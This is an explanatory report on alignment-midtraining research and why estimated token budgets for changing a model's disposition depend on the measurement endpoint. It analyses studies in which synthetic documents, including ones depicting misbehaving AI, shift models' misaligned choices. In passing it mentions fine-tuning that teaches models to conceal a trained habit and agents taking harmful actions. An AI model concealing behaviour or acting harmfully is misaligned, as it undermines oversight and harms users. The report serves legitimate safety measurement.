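# Why estimated token budgets for disposition change depend on the chosen endpoint

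## What a token budget for changing a model's disposition measures

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text. Tokens are words or parts of words, and developers measure training data by counting them. A token budget is an estimate of how many tokens of specially chosen text it takes to change how a model tends to behave. For example, the change might make the model more likely to point out a mistake in its own work, or less likely to agree with a user who is wrong. The estimate is a single number, but it can depend a good deal on how researchers measure the change, not just on the model and the text.

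### From released checkpoint to assistant

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is convenient to follow because the institute published the data and saved weights from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of text prediction. The 7-billion-parameter version was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 billion tokens that taught it to handle long documents. The basic training step compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely in future.

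The result is a base model, which is trained only to predict text. It will continue a recipe or a quarrel equally well and has no settled role as a helper. The label is slightly imprecise here because the Olmo team included instructions and worked reasoning in the middle stage to prepare the model for later training.

One way to change a model's behaviour is continued pretraining, which means taking a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and training it further on new documents in the same way as before. The documents are often synthetic news stories, textbook chapters or memos, written by another model, in which AI systems behave in the intended way. Names for this procedure vary, even within a single paper. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) calls its procedure both mid-training and continued pretraining, and describes it as mechanically equivalent to "synthetic document finetuning".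 A study's label is therefore a poor guide to the procedure it used.

The dose is the number of intervention tokens. It is often smaller than the total number of training tokens, because many teams add replay data, which is ordinary pretraining text that limits the loss of older abilities that training only on new documents can cause. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, mix documents and replay in equal parts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, do the same in an experiment with a billion tokens of continued pretraining, so the dose is the 500 million tokens of documents about AI behaviour. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a run on about 340 million tokens of the same kind of document with no replay.

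Measuring the effect of the documents also requires a control arm, which is the same model given the same training without the intervention documents. Otherwise the effect of their content can't be separated from the effect of more training on anything. In *Teach reality, not ethics*, Northen and Wang (2026) wrote a corpus about how people and AI systems depend on living ecosystems, and a control corpus that matched it in length, style and reasoning but left out the ecology. They tested how often each model found the option that left every party whole. The untouched model found it in 55% of 40 scenarios, the treated model in 82.5% and the control in 42.5%. The treated model therefore scored 27.5 points above the untouched model and 40 points above the control. These gains differ by only five scenarios in a single training run, so the difference may well be noise, but with a cut-off at 30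 points, the result would count as a success only in the comparison with the control.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, and Olmo 3 goes through the three usual kinds. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on example conversations. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Some experiments add a short elicitation fine-tuning on the test task itself, to teach the format and bring out a disposition that earlier training instilled.

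A researcher can take a reading at three points along this path:

1. Straight after continued pretraining, by presenting a question with two written answers and looking up the probability the model assigns to each. This is a likelihood probe. The model generates nothing, and the result is often a log-odds, the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's.
2. At the same checkpoint, by letting the model write. The researcher draws one token at a time according to the model's probabilities until there is a full reply, repeats this many times, and counts how many replies show the behaviour. This is sampled behaviour.
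3. After post-training, by testing the assistant. This is a post-training evaluation, and it can use either kind of reading.

Even with no intervention, a model's disposition can change from one training stage to the next. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tracked how readily models give way to a user. They showed a model a short moral story, wrote its first verdict for it ("wrong" or "acceptable"), and had the user state the opposite opinion. They then measured the probability that the model's second verdict would flip, minus the same probability after a neutral remark. For Olmo 3 7B, this difference was 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage and 0.59 only 2,000 steps into the next, which introduces instruction data. It was 0.54 in the final base model. From there, post-training lowered it in the version that answers directly and raised it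 in the version that reasons at length first, by roughly 0.15 or less in each case.

### Disposition, knowledge and ability

A disposition is a model's tendency to act one way rather than another across a stated class of situations. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) uses "propensity" for much the same thing and contrasts it with capability. More capability helps on a task, or at least does no harm, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. For example, extreme caution about risk ruins a decision about as surely as recklessness does. The paper also describes a system that can assign staff to jobs optimally but tends to hand out responsibilities by gender or age instead.

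The phrase "a stated class of situations" matters in that definition because a propensity score depends on the mix of situations in the test. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object to the usual single score for this reason. Adding more cases where the right action is easy improves the score, even if the model hasn't changed.

Knowing a rule is different from being disposed to follow it. Suppose the training documents describe AI bookkeepers who report errors in a ledger even when nobody has asked for a check. One test is to ask the model what such a bookkeeper should do about an error. Another is to give it a ledger and tell it to look for errors. A third is to give it a ledger containing an error, ask for a summary of the month's spending, and see whether the summary mentions the error. Only the third measures the disposition, and a model could fail it every time while always passing the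 other two.

A model can endorse a rule that it rarely follows. Baines and colleagues trained a model on documents about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships. They found that changing 2% of the later fine-tuning examples cut its charter-following choices from 90% to 13%, while it recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before. *Mind the Gap* similarly distinguishes stated preferences, which researchers collect with survey-style questions, from revealed preferences, which they infer from what a model chooses in a detailed scenario. A token budget for getting a model to state a rule is valid for that purpose, but it doesn't measure how many tokens it takes to get the model to act on the rule.

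### The definition

Take a base model and a dose d. Let M(d) be the model after continued pretraining with d intervention tokens, and C(d) its matched control. An endpoint E is the full measurement that turns a model into a number, scored so that a higher number means more of the intended disposition. The effect of the dose is E(M(d)) − E(C(d)), and a plot of this effect against d is the dose-response curve. A threshold t is the effect size at which a study declares that the disposition has shifted. The token budget is then

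B(E, t) = the smallest d for which E(M(d)) − E(C(d)) ≥ t.

E and t both appear on the left-hand side, and B has no value until both are specified. Some invented numbers for the bookkeeping case illustrate this. They all describe one series of models trained on one set of documents.

| Dose (intervention tokens) | Effect on a likelihood probe | Effect on the finished assistant's written replies |
|---|---|---|
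| 5 million | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 20 million | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 80 million | 0.30 | 0.21 |

With a threshold of 0.20, the budget is 20 million tokens when measured on the probe and 80 million when measured on the replies. With a threshold of 0.05, the budgets are 5 million and 20 million. With a threshold of 0.25, the probe budget is still 20 million, but none of the doses is enough to reach the threshold on the replies. Depending on the threshold and the measure, one could defensibly report a budget of 5, 20 or 80 million tokens, or report that no dose was enough.

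Baines and colleagues got that last outcome with Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model they tried. They trained it on 1 million, 5 million and 50 million tokens and saw no effect on its behaviour at any of these amounts. This shows only that the budget for that model and test, if there is one, is above 50 million tokens.

Researchers try only a handful of doses, so the smallest one that works usually overestimates the true minimum, which lies between it and the last dose that failed. A larger dose may not work. If the curve rises and then falls, a model can cross the threshold at 20 million tokens and be back below it at 80 million.

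### The four choices inside an endpoint

Two studies that both report "behaviour after training" can have different endpoints. Specifying an endpoint requires four choices, shown here for the invented bookkeeping case.

| Choice | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Quantity: a probability or a sampled act | The probability of "one entry looks wrong" against "everything balances", or the share of 500 written summaries that mention the bad entry |
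| Training stage | The checkpoint straight after the documents, or the assistant made from it |
| Distance of the test from the training documents | A company ledger like those in the documents, or a hospital drug chart |
| Scoring rule | A summary that calls the entry "unusual" but never "wrong" counts as a report, or it doesn't |

With two options for each choice there are already sixteen endpoints, and each can have its own curve.

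Whether training appears to change a model's disposition can depend on how closely the test questions match the training documents. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions, each offering an AI system an aligned and a misaligned action. They generated training documents about the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503. When they pretrained a model with about 1% of its data depicting misbehaving AI, its rate of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents was 51%, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. On the remaining questions, both models scored 40%. If the endpoint were a five-point change, this dose would reach it only on the first set. Documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9% on the first set and from 40% to 6% on the second, so the effect does not always shrink much on questions without matching documents.

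Scoring rules can change a result substantially. In one of Northen and Wang's tests, the model splits a quota between a harmful and a harmless source. For gold or timber, any extraction from the harmful source counts as a failure; for water or food, only extraction beyond the sustainable half does. The same modest extraction therefore fails for gold but passes for water. Scoring also matters in Huang and Cai's test, which includes a neutral remark that applies no pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B had a 0.46 average probability of abandoning its verdict after that remark. Counting every change of verdict as giving way to the user would have included all of that 0.46. Subtracting it leaves the 0.24.

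### Why anyone wants the number

A token budget is most obviously useful for planning, since a developer who wants to add documents about good conduct to a training run has to decide how many to write and how much computing time to use on them. Anthropic's "Model Spec midtraining" trains a model on documents about the written rules it should follow. Anthropic fixed this stage at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning afterwards from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. When OpenAI's experiment found no meaningful gain in chat and agent tests, its researchers raised the possibility that 340 million tokens had been too few. They may be right about those tests, but the same number of tokens was enough for at least one other endpoint, because it separated their models in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents.

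A token budget can also help developers judge the risk from harmful text already in the training data. Web text contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and Tice and colleagues found that a filter for AI-related content flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. If a small dose of such text can make a model behave worse, developers have a reason to filter it or outweigh it. An endpoint that hardly moves is dangerous here, because it makes the harmful dose look larger than it is and can lead developers to underestimate the risk. When they are planning an intervention, the danger is an endpoint that moves too easily, because the budget comes out too small and the intervention falls short.

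Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues trained from scratch took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors. Their continued pretraining took much less compute, since it added only a billion tokens to a model already trained on 550 billion. How well it can replace training from scratch again depends on whether the models are measured before or after post-training. In base models, adding the documents late produced the largest changes. After post-training, the models that had seen aligned documents throughout did slightly better, with 13.2% misaligned choices against 15.2% for continued pretraining, though they had also received about ten times as many document tokens.

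Post-training also takes time. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it took about nine of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* that every change to the documents requires another round of post-training before anyone can measure the result. This makes a surrogate endpoint appealing, since it is an early measurement that takes fewer resources and is used in place of the outcome that matters.

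Relying on a single endpoint can mislead, as an experiment with Llama-3.3-70B shows. Researchers trained two versions of the model on documents describing an unusual habit. For the first, they trained the finished assistant directly. For the second, they trained the base model and added the resulting weight changes to the assistant. On a probe of whether the model treated companies and people invented for the documents as real, the first version scored 95 out of 100 and the second 98. On a separate 100-point measure of how strongly the model's replies showed the habit, the first scored 75 and the second 43, compared with 27 for the untreated assistant. Further fine-tuning, meant to teach the models to conceal the habit in unrelated contexts, then reduced that 32-point gap to about two points.

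## One set of trained models that yields several different budgets

The bookkeeping numbers above are fictional, but the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues provides real ones of the same kind. They trained copies of a base model on several doses of the same documents, then gave every copy the same instruction training. Some copies also received one of four versions of a short elicitation fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues ran the same test on every copy and published the results for nearly every combination, so anyone can pick a threshold and calculate a separate token budget for each version.

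### The shipping task

In the experiment's invented world, which Baines and colleagues call Dispatch, an AI clerk assigns trading voyages, or runs, to crews. The clerk sees a docket listing the open runs and the available crews, with each crew's skill, specialties, work record and price quote. It can follow either of two rules. Under the Coin rule, it picks the crew with the lowest total quote, which leaves the operator the most profit. Under the Charter, it disregards price and picks the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year. A crew qualifies if it is skilled enough for the run, has done fewer than three runs that week and holds any specialty the run requires. Days since the last assignment, deferrals and registry rank break any ties, in that order.

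Price doesn't affect a crew's place under the Charter, so the researchers could make the two rules agree or disagree by changing the quotes. In one example, five crews bid for a run of difficulty 4, and only Kest, with a skill of 5, is good enough. Kest's quote is 405 coins and the next cheapest is 510, so a clerk that answers "Kest" could be following either rule. If Kest's quote were 600, the researchers could tell from the answer which rule the clerk was following.

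The documents used to teach the rules imitate a shipping office's paperwork, including manuals, incident reports, meeting minutes, job descriptions and dozens of other types. Language models wrote one set about clerks who aim to apply the Charter exactly and another about clerks who aim to maximise profit. To keep the two sets comparable, a planning model that was given neither rule chose the titles, audiences and topics, and a writing model wrote each document twice, once for each rule. About half of the documents work through a concrete case, and the rest describe the practice without one.

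The fullest set of doses is for Gemma 3 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. Each copy went through these steps:

1. Continued pretraining on Charter or Coin documents, mixed in equal parts with replay data. The control arm received the same total number of tokens, all of them replay. For the largest dose, the model card *scimt-dispatch-final-v1* lists 50 million tokens of documents and 50 million of replay, against 100 million of replay for the control.
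2. Instruction training on 100 million tokens of example conversations.
3. For most copies, elicitation fine-tuning on 8,192 dockets with the right answer attached, which was usually a single line naming the crew.
4. A test on dockets where the two rules pick different crews, in layouts that the elicitation examples had not used. Each model made 3,000 assignments.

Each model was trained on its documents four times. The doses below count every repetition, so the 50-million-token dose contains 12.5 million tokens of distinct text. Counting only distinct text would make every budget a quarter as large.

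The four versions of the elicitation fine-tuning differ only in which dockets they contain:

- Agreement only: both rules pick the same crew in all 8,192 examples.
- 2% Coin: in 164 of the 8,192 examples the rules disagree, and the given answer is the cheapest crew.
- 2% Charter: in the same number of examples the rules disagree, and the given answer is the Charter's crew.
- 100% Charter: the rules disagree in every example, and the answer is always the Charter's crew.

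### Five readings and their budgets

The table shows how often the 12B models picked the Charter's crew when the rules disagreed. The first number in each cell is for the model trained on Charter documents and the second is for its control.

| Elicitation fine-tuning | 1 million tokens | 5 million | 19 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% / 8% | 37% / 8% | 36% / 8% | 38% / 7% |
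| Agreement only | 18% / 21% | 39% / 29% | 49% / 18% | 65% / 22% |
| 2% Coin | 7% / 9% | 7% / 8% | 9% / 6% | 9% / 8% |
| 2% Charter | 79% / 70% | 72% / 73% | 85% / 73% | 88% / 65% |
| 100% Charter | 97% / 97% | 98% / 95% | 98% / 97% | 98% / 98% |

Baines and colleagues set no threshold and report no token budgets. The budgets in the next table were calculated for this report from their published percentages, using a threshold of 20 percentage points above the control.

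| Elicitation fine-tuning | Effect at 1, 5, 19 and 50 million tokens (points) | Token budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21, 29, 28, 31 | At most 1 million |
| Agreement only | −3, 10, 31, 43 | About 9 million |
| 2% Coin | −2, −1, 3, 1 | Not reached by 50 million |
| 2% Charter | 9, −1, 12, 23 | About 38 million |
| 100% Charter | 0, 3, 1, 0 | Undefined |

When the effect crosses 20 points between two tested doses, the budget comes from interpolating between them on a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling of the dose as an equal step. With agreement-only examples, the effect is 10 points at 5 million tokens and 31 at 19 million. Twenty points is 10/21 of the way from 10 to 31, so the budget is 5 × (19/5)^(10/21), or about 9.4 million tokens. Without interpolation, the budget would be 19 million, the smallest tested dose that reached 20 points.

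Two of the rows have no budget, for different reasons. After the 2% Coin examples, the Charter documents made almost no difference, although there was plenty of room for one. After the 100% Charter examples, the controls already chose the Charter's crew at least 95% of the time. No dose could add 20 points, so the test can't measure how many tokens the documents need.

The ranking of the rows depends on the threshold. At 20 points, the models with no elicitation fine-tuning appear to need about a ninth of the dose that the agreement-only models need. At 30 points, the same interpolation gives about 36 million tokens for the models without it and 18 million for the agreement-only models. The curves cross because the first starts high and barely rises, while the second starts below zero and climbs steeply.

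The 38 million figure is fragile because it depends on a control that scored 65% at the largest dose, while the other three scored 70% to 73%. If the average of all four controls replaces it, the effect at 50 million tokens is 18 points and no budget can be estimated. The same substitution barely changes the agreement-only budget, which falls from about 9 million to 8 million.

### How unreadable answers create an early effect

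The lowest budget, at most 1 million tokens, comes mostly from how the test scores answers that the scoring program can't read. Without elicitation fine-tuning, 76% to 79% of the control models' outputs contained no readable assignment, and the test counted each of these as a failure to pick the Charter's crew. Training on documents about dispatch clerks of any kind seems to fix much of this. The unreadable share was 25% with 1 million tokens of Charter documents and 15% with 1 million tokens of Coin documents.

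A fairer comparison uses only the answers that named either the Charter's crew or the cheapest one. Among these, the Charter models and the controls both named the Charter's crew about 70% of the time at every dose. Under this scoring rule, the documents have no visible effect before elicitation, and the budget changes from "at most 1 million" to "not reached by 50 million" even though the models and their outputs are the same.

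The original score is misleading for the Coin models, which were trained on documents about maximising profit. At 5 million tokens, they picked the Charter's crew 30% of the time, 22 points above the control, which would imply that 5 million tokens of these documents are enough to instil the Charter. But among answers that named one of the two crews, the Charter's share was only 49%, so the documents had moved the models towards profit, as intended.

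Leaving out unreadable answers can introduce its own bias. Only about a fifth of the control outputs were readable, and they may come from easier dockets, in which case the two arms are no longer being compared on the same questions. Elicitation fine-tuning is a cleaner solution because it teaches every model the format. After fine-tuning on the agreement-only examples, no more than 2% of any 12B model's outputs were unreadable. At the largest dose, the Charter's share of the two relevant answers was then 69% for the Charter model and 24% for the control, a difference that format doesn't explain.

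The control fell surprisingly far. The agreement-only examples favour neither rule, but after fine-tuning on them the control chose mostly by price. The lowest total may be easier to learn than an ordered list of tests. If so, the Charter documents mainly stopped the model from settling on price during fine-tuning, and a test before fine-tuning couldn't have detected that. This is only one interpretation of the numbers, and the control's starting share of 70% is based on about a tenth of its outputs.

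Measuring before elicitation also misses a difference between two versions of the corpus. Baines and colleagues replaced every document containing a worked case with one that only described the practice, and kept the dose at 50 million tokens. Before elicitation, the models trained on the two versions each picked the Charter's crew 38% of the time, so a team choosing between the corpora at that point would have had no reason to prefer either. After agreement-only examples, the model trained on worked cases scored 65% and the other scored 37%, against 22% for the control. Without worked cases, the effect is 15 points, so the 9-million-token budget applies only to documents that include them.

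### Larger and smaller models

Applying the same 20-point threshold to the other models gives the budgets below. GLM-4.5-Air is a 110-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Model | No elicitation | Agreement only | 2% Charter | 2% Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Not reached by 50 million | Not reached by 50 million | Not reached by 50 million | Not reached by 50 million |
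| Gemma 3 12B | At most 1 million | About 9 million | About 38 million | Not reached by 50 million |
| Gemma 3 27B | About 25 million | About 25 million | Not reached by 190 million | Not reached by 190 million |
| GLM-4.5-Air | At most 20 million | At most 20 million | Not reached by 190 million | Not reached by 190 million |

The ninefold gap between the first two columns at 12B vanishes at 27B, so a budget on one endpoint can't be converted into a budget on another at a fixed rate. The gap closes partly because fewer of the 27B controls' early outputs were unreadable (42% to 59%). For GLM-4.5-Air without elicitation, the effect was 21 points at 20 million tokens and 17 at 190 million, so it reached the threshold and then fell below it. The drop may be due to a change in training recipe, since the 20-million-token dose used an earlier one.

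Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, failed less completely than the agreement-only results alone suggest. With 2% Charter examples, the version trained on 50 million tokens of Charter documents picked the Charter's crew 26% of the time, against 11% for its control. That 15-point difference would count as a success under a 10-point threshold, though it is only one cell in a large table and may be chance.

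The budget also depends on which disposition the documents teach. After agreement-only examples, the 12B model trained on 50 million tokens of Coin documents picked the cheapest crew 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the control. This 12-point effect is below a threshold that the Charter documents pass easily. The Coin documents had less to change because the control already preferred the cheapest crew.

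### What 164 examples can undo

After training on 190 million tokens of Charter documents and then on agreement-only examples, GLM-4.5-Air picked the Charter's crew 90% of the time, against 37% for the control. Replacing 2% of the examples with Coin examples cut those rates to 13% and 5%, so the documents' effect shrank from 53 points to 8. Baines and colleagues also trained a version on a billion tokens of Charter documents, but without a matching control. It scored 89% after agreement-only examples and 17% with the 2% Coin examples, so about five times as many tokens raised the score with Coin examples by about four points.

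The 164 conflicting examples are only 2% of the data, but they contain all the evidence about which rule to follow, and all of it favors price. In the other 8,028 examples, both rules give the same answer. The conflicting examples also use the same task as the test, which helps explain why so few have such a large effect. The controls show how strong such evidence is. Adding 164 Charter examples raised their average from about 22% to 70%, a slightly larger gain than 50 million tokens of Charter documents produced in the 12B model.

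One-sided evidence can't be the whole explanation, though. In another run with GLM-4.5-Air, 80% of the examples were agreement dockets, 10% were conflicts with the Charter's answer and 10% were conflicts with the Coin answer. The conflicting examples balanced each other but still removed most of the benefit of the documents.

The effect of Coin documents persisted better in one case. At 190 million tokens, the GLM-4.5-Air model trained on them still picked the cheapest crew 46% of the time after training with 2% Charter examples, compared with 9% for the control. It is the only model in the study that Baines and colleagues describe as significantly resistant to conflicting examples.

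Baines and colleagues found that the model could still recite the Charter by comparing two GLM-4.5-Air models, one trained with agreement-only examples and one with 2% Coin examples. They gave both models a multiple-choice quiz with 14 questions on each of the Charter's seven clauses for choosing a crew. They also asked both to explain how they would choose a crew and to answer questions from outside shipping, such as how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses. The two models scored nearly the same on all three. If the quiz were the endpoint, the documents would look as effective after the conflicting examples as before them.

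Baines and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B models trained on Charter documents to follow the Charter, mentioning it only by name. This didn't significantly narrow the gap between the models' knowledge of the Charter and their behavior, but pasting the full rules into the prompt helped.

Conflicting examples had a milder effect in a replication in the same paper. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) reported in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the Anthropic method mentioned earlier, training on documents about a model's own rules, greatly reduced harmful actions by models working as agents. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and replaced some of the later fine-tuning examples with answers that broke the rules.

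| Rule-breaking examples | Harmful actions with the documents | Harmful actions without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

The model trained on the documents did five times worse than it had earlier, but its advantage over its control fell only from 38 points to 34. Baines and colleagues stress the first change, which is the right one to consider when deciding whether to deploy the model. A token budget, however, measures what the documents add, and by that measure making 2% of the examples bad did little harm here but nearly eliminated the effect in Dispatch. With 20% bad examples, the model's rate reached 67%, the same as before any of this training, though it still did better than the model without the documents.

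The replication also tried a stricter definition of the effect. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, documents linked a liking for cream cheese to a broader value, either affordability or pro-American sentiment. Later fine-tuning taught the model to like cream cheese, to test whether it would also adopt the broader value. Documents praising affordability might make a model favour affordability on their own, and a comparison with an untreated control would count that as success. Baines and colleagues therefore measured the documents' effect with the cream-cheese fine-tuning and subtracted their effect without it. Across both values and six models, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the result was 16 points for pro-American sentiment and −4 for affordability.

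### Rules that the fine-tuning never shows

The Dispatch results so far all concern Charter clauses that the elicitation examples exercised. Two other clauses, the weekly limit on runs and the tie-break by deferrals, were covered in the documents but never decided the answer in those examples. On test questions that one of these two clauses decided, the 12B models trained on 50 million tokens of Charter documents showed no major gain over the control, with or without worked cases in the documents. The same dose produced a 43-point effect on the other clauses. Baines and colleagues conclude from their wider set of experiments that models learn such rules robustly only when demonstrations appear in the documents or in the later training.

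Baines and colleagues found a different pattern in a second setting, a fictional version of Python called Python 4. They tested eight of the fourteen features described in the documents. The elicitation examples used four of these rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons, and left out the other four, such as writing AND and OR in capitals. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air used the four omitted rules on problems that called for them.

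| Elicitation examples | Control | 40 million tokens | 200 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 40.6% | 74.6% |
| 256 | 0.2% | 27.7% | 67.8% |
| 1,024 | 0.0% | 10.5% | 49.6% |

With a 20-point threshold, the budget is at most 40 million tokens with no elicitation or with 256 elicitation examples, and about 59 million with 1,024. In Dispatch, elicitation fine-tuning brought out the trained behaviour for the clauses it exercised. For the omitted Python rules, models showed less of the trained behaviour after more elicitation fine-tuning, which surprised Baines and colleagues.

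For the four rules that the examples did use, the documents' advantage shrank because the control improved more. Before elicitation, the model trained on 200 million tokens used these rules 76% of the time and the control never did. After 1,024 examples, the trained model used them 91% of the time and the control 77%. The documents' advantage therefore meets a 20-point threshold only before elicitation, even though the trained model improved throughout.

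Counting solved problems would have given a more favorable result. As the dose rose, models solved more of the problems whose reference solutions used the omitted rules, but almost always with a workaround, such as multiplying matrices with nested lists instead of the new language's operator. The increase had at first looked like evidence that they had learned those rules. Success on the problems measures whether a model can program in Python 4, not whether it tends to write Python 4 as the documents describe it.

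Baines and colleagues also replaced part of the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They took the weight changes from training on 56 million tokens of Python 4 documents and added them to the finished assistant version of Gemma 4 31B. The resulting model could not solve any of the test problems. After a warm-up on 512 examples, they trained it on another 512 problems with access to an interpreter, rewarding solutions that ran without warnings and passed every test. Use of the four rules practised in this training climbed above 70%. Use of the omitted rules also rose, unlike in the supervised runs, but levelled off at around 20%. The researchers suggest this rise may partly reflect how low the model started.

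They also ran reinforcement learning in Dispatch, on dockets where the two rules agree. The reward rose, but that doesn't show which rule a model follows, since either one earns the reward. After supervised fine-tuning of the same starting models, which were built on the assistant version of Gemma 4 26B, the Charter model picked the Charter's crew 40% of the time and the control picked it 20% of the time. With 2% Coin examples, the figures were 29% and 20%. The conflicting examples therefore did less damage than in the 12B model, although the comparison is rough because the control was matched to a smaller dose than the Charter model received.

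### Limits of the data

Most cells in these tables come from a single training run, so differences of a few points between them could be chance. With 3,000 assignments per model, the percentages are fairly precise for each trained model, but a second model trained the same way might score differently. Baines and colleagues note that frontier developers probably have better training recipes than theirs. A better recipe could lower every budget here.

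The paper gives the size of the conflicting data as 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens in different places, so it is safer to describe it as 164 examples out of 8,192. Each example is 300 to 1,200 tokens long, but the model trains only on the answer, which is about 2% of that. The examples that overrode 50 million tokens of documents therefore contain at most a few thousand tokens that the model trains on in each pass.

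Baines and colleagues also did not use a likelihood probe on the choice itself. They recorded which crew each model named, but not the probabilities it gave to the Charter's crew and the cheapest one. If a model names the Charter's crew 9% of the time, we can't tell from these results whether it came close to naming that crew in the other cases or gave it almost no chance.

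## What likelihood probes measure and where they mislead

A likelihood probe could have shown how close each Dispatch model came to naming the other crew. Researchers score such probes with several formulas, and the choice of formula alone can change which answer a model appears to favour.

### The main formulas

A language model produces a probability for every possible next token at every position in a text, so one pass over a question and its answer is enough to score the answer. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe the steps. The researcher joins the question x to the answer y, runs the model over both, looks up the probability it gave to each of the answer's n tokens, and adds the logarithms:

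log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This is the log-probability of the whole continuation. Its exponential is the chance that the model would write exactly those tokens if it sampled from the end of the question.

Every extra token lowers the summed log-probability, which favors short answers, so many researchers divide by length. *LUMOS* (2026) divides by the number of tokens and converts the result back into a probability, exp[(1/n) log P(y | x)], which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Others divide by characters or bytes, because two models may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Another correction subtracts the answer's log-probability after an uninformative prompt such as "Answer:". The difference measures how much more likely the question made the answer.

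A different approach is to list the options in the prompt under letters and compare the probabilities of the letters. With two options, the normalised score for the first is

P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)].

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, scored models this way on questions from US opinion polls. They counted only the probability on the listed answer letters, and measured refusal separately as the refusal option's share of that total.

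When one answer is aligned (y⁺) and the other misaligned (y⁻), a convenient summary is the log-odds:

L = log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x)

L is positive when the aligned answer is the more probable one. Multiplying both probabilities by the same factor doesn't change L. The two answers can be full sentences or letters.

The bookkeeping case, with invented numbers, shows how these scores can conflict. Suppose a user gives a model a ledger containing an error and asks how the month looks. The aligned answer is "One entry looks wrong", and the model assigns its four tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The misaligned answer is "Everything balances", whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. After the bare prompt "Answer:", the full answers have probabilities of 0.0005 and 0.004, respectively. When the prompt lists them as options A and B, the letters have probabilities of 0.12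 and 0.08, and the remaining 0.80 goes to other tokens.

| Score | "One entry looks wrong" | "Everything balances" | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the whole answer | −4.61 | −3.91 | Misaligned |
| Divided by tokens (4 and 2) | −1.15 | −1.96 | Aligned |
| Divided by characters (21 and 19) | −0.219 | −0.206 | Misaligned |
| Minus the log-probability after "Answer:" | 3.00 | 1.61 | Aligned |
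| Letter probability, normalised | 0.60 | 0.40 | Aligned |
| Log-odds of the whole answers | −0.69 (a single score) | | Misaligned |

The log-odds row must agree with the first row because it is the difference between that row's two numbers. Log-odds computed from the letters would be 0.41, in favour of the aligned answer. It helps to give both answers the same length in tokens and characters, since that would remove much of the conflict among the first three rows.

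Real models show similar reversals. On a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues found that Falcon-7B got 40% right when they scored the text of each answer and 26%, about what guessing would give, when they scored letters. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 50% and 72%. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared six Norwegian models that differed only in their training text. One evaluation set-up scored answer texts and counted correct choices, while the other used letters and averaged the probability of the correct one. The set-ups also differed in how they adjusted and combined scores. The two rankings were largely reversed, and the training text that came first in one came last in the other. These were tests of ability, but a test of disposition that uses the same formulas has the same problem.

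The formulas also have different units, so a threshold set for one can't be used for another. If training doubles the probability of "One entry looks wrong" and leaves the alternative's probability unchanged, the log-odds rise by 0.69 but the per-token score rises by 0.17. With a threshold of 0.5, this would be a change of disposition on the first measure but not on the second.

### Why a small dose can move a probe

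Continued pretraining minimises a loss, which for a document of T tokens is

loss = −(1/T) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)].

Apart from the minus sign, this is the per-token score from the previous table, computed on the training documents instead of the test answer. If the documents often contain the phrase "one entry looks wrong", training directly raises the probability of that phrase, whether or not the model's choices change.

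Suppose training raises the probability of "entry" after "One" from 0.4 to 0.8, and of "looks" after that from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability of the whole answer rises from 0.01 to 0.032, and the log-odds move from −0.69 to 0.47. The change in sign suggests that the model now favors reporting the error. But it still begins 10% of its replies with "One" and 10% with "Everything". If the replies beginning with "One" already reported the error in other words, such as "One item seems off", then training has only moved probability from one wording of the report to another, and sampled replies would contain as many reports as before.

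The logarithm makes early changes look large. A model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then converts these scores to probabilities. If training raises one token's logit by a small amount δ and leaves the rest alone, the token's log-probability rises by about (1 − p)δ, where p is its current probability. The rise is about 0.99δ for a token at 1% and about 0.1δ for a token at 90%. A log-probability can therefore climb steeply over the first few million training tokens and then flatten. It also rises by 2.3 whether a phrase goes from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand or from 5% to 50%, although only the second change would matter to a user.

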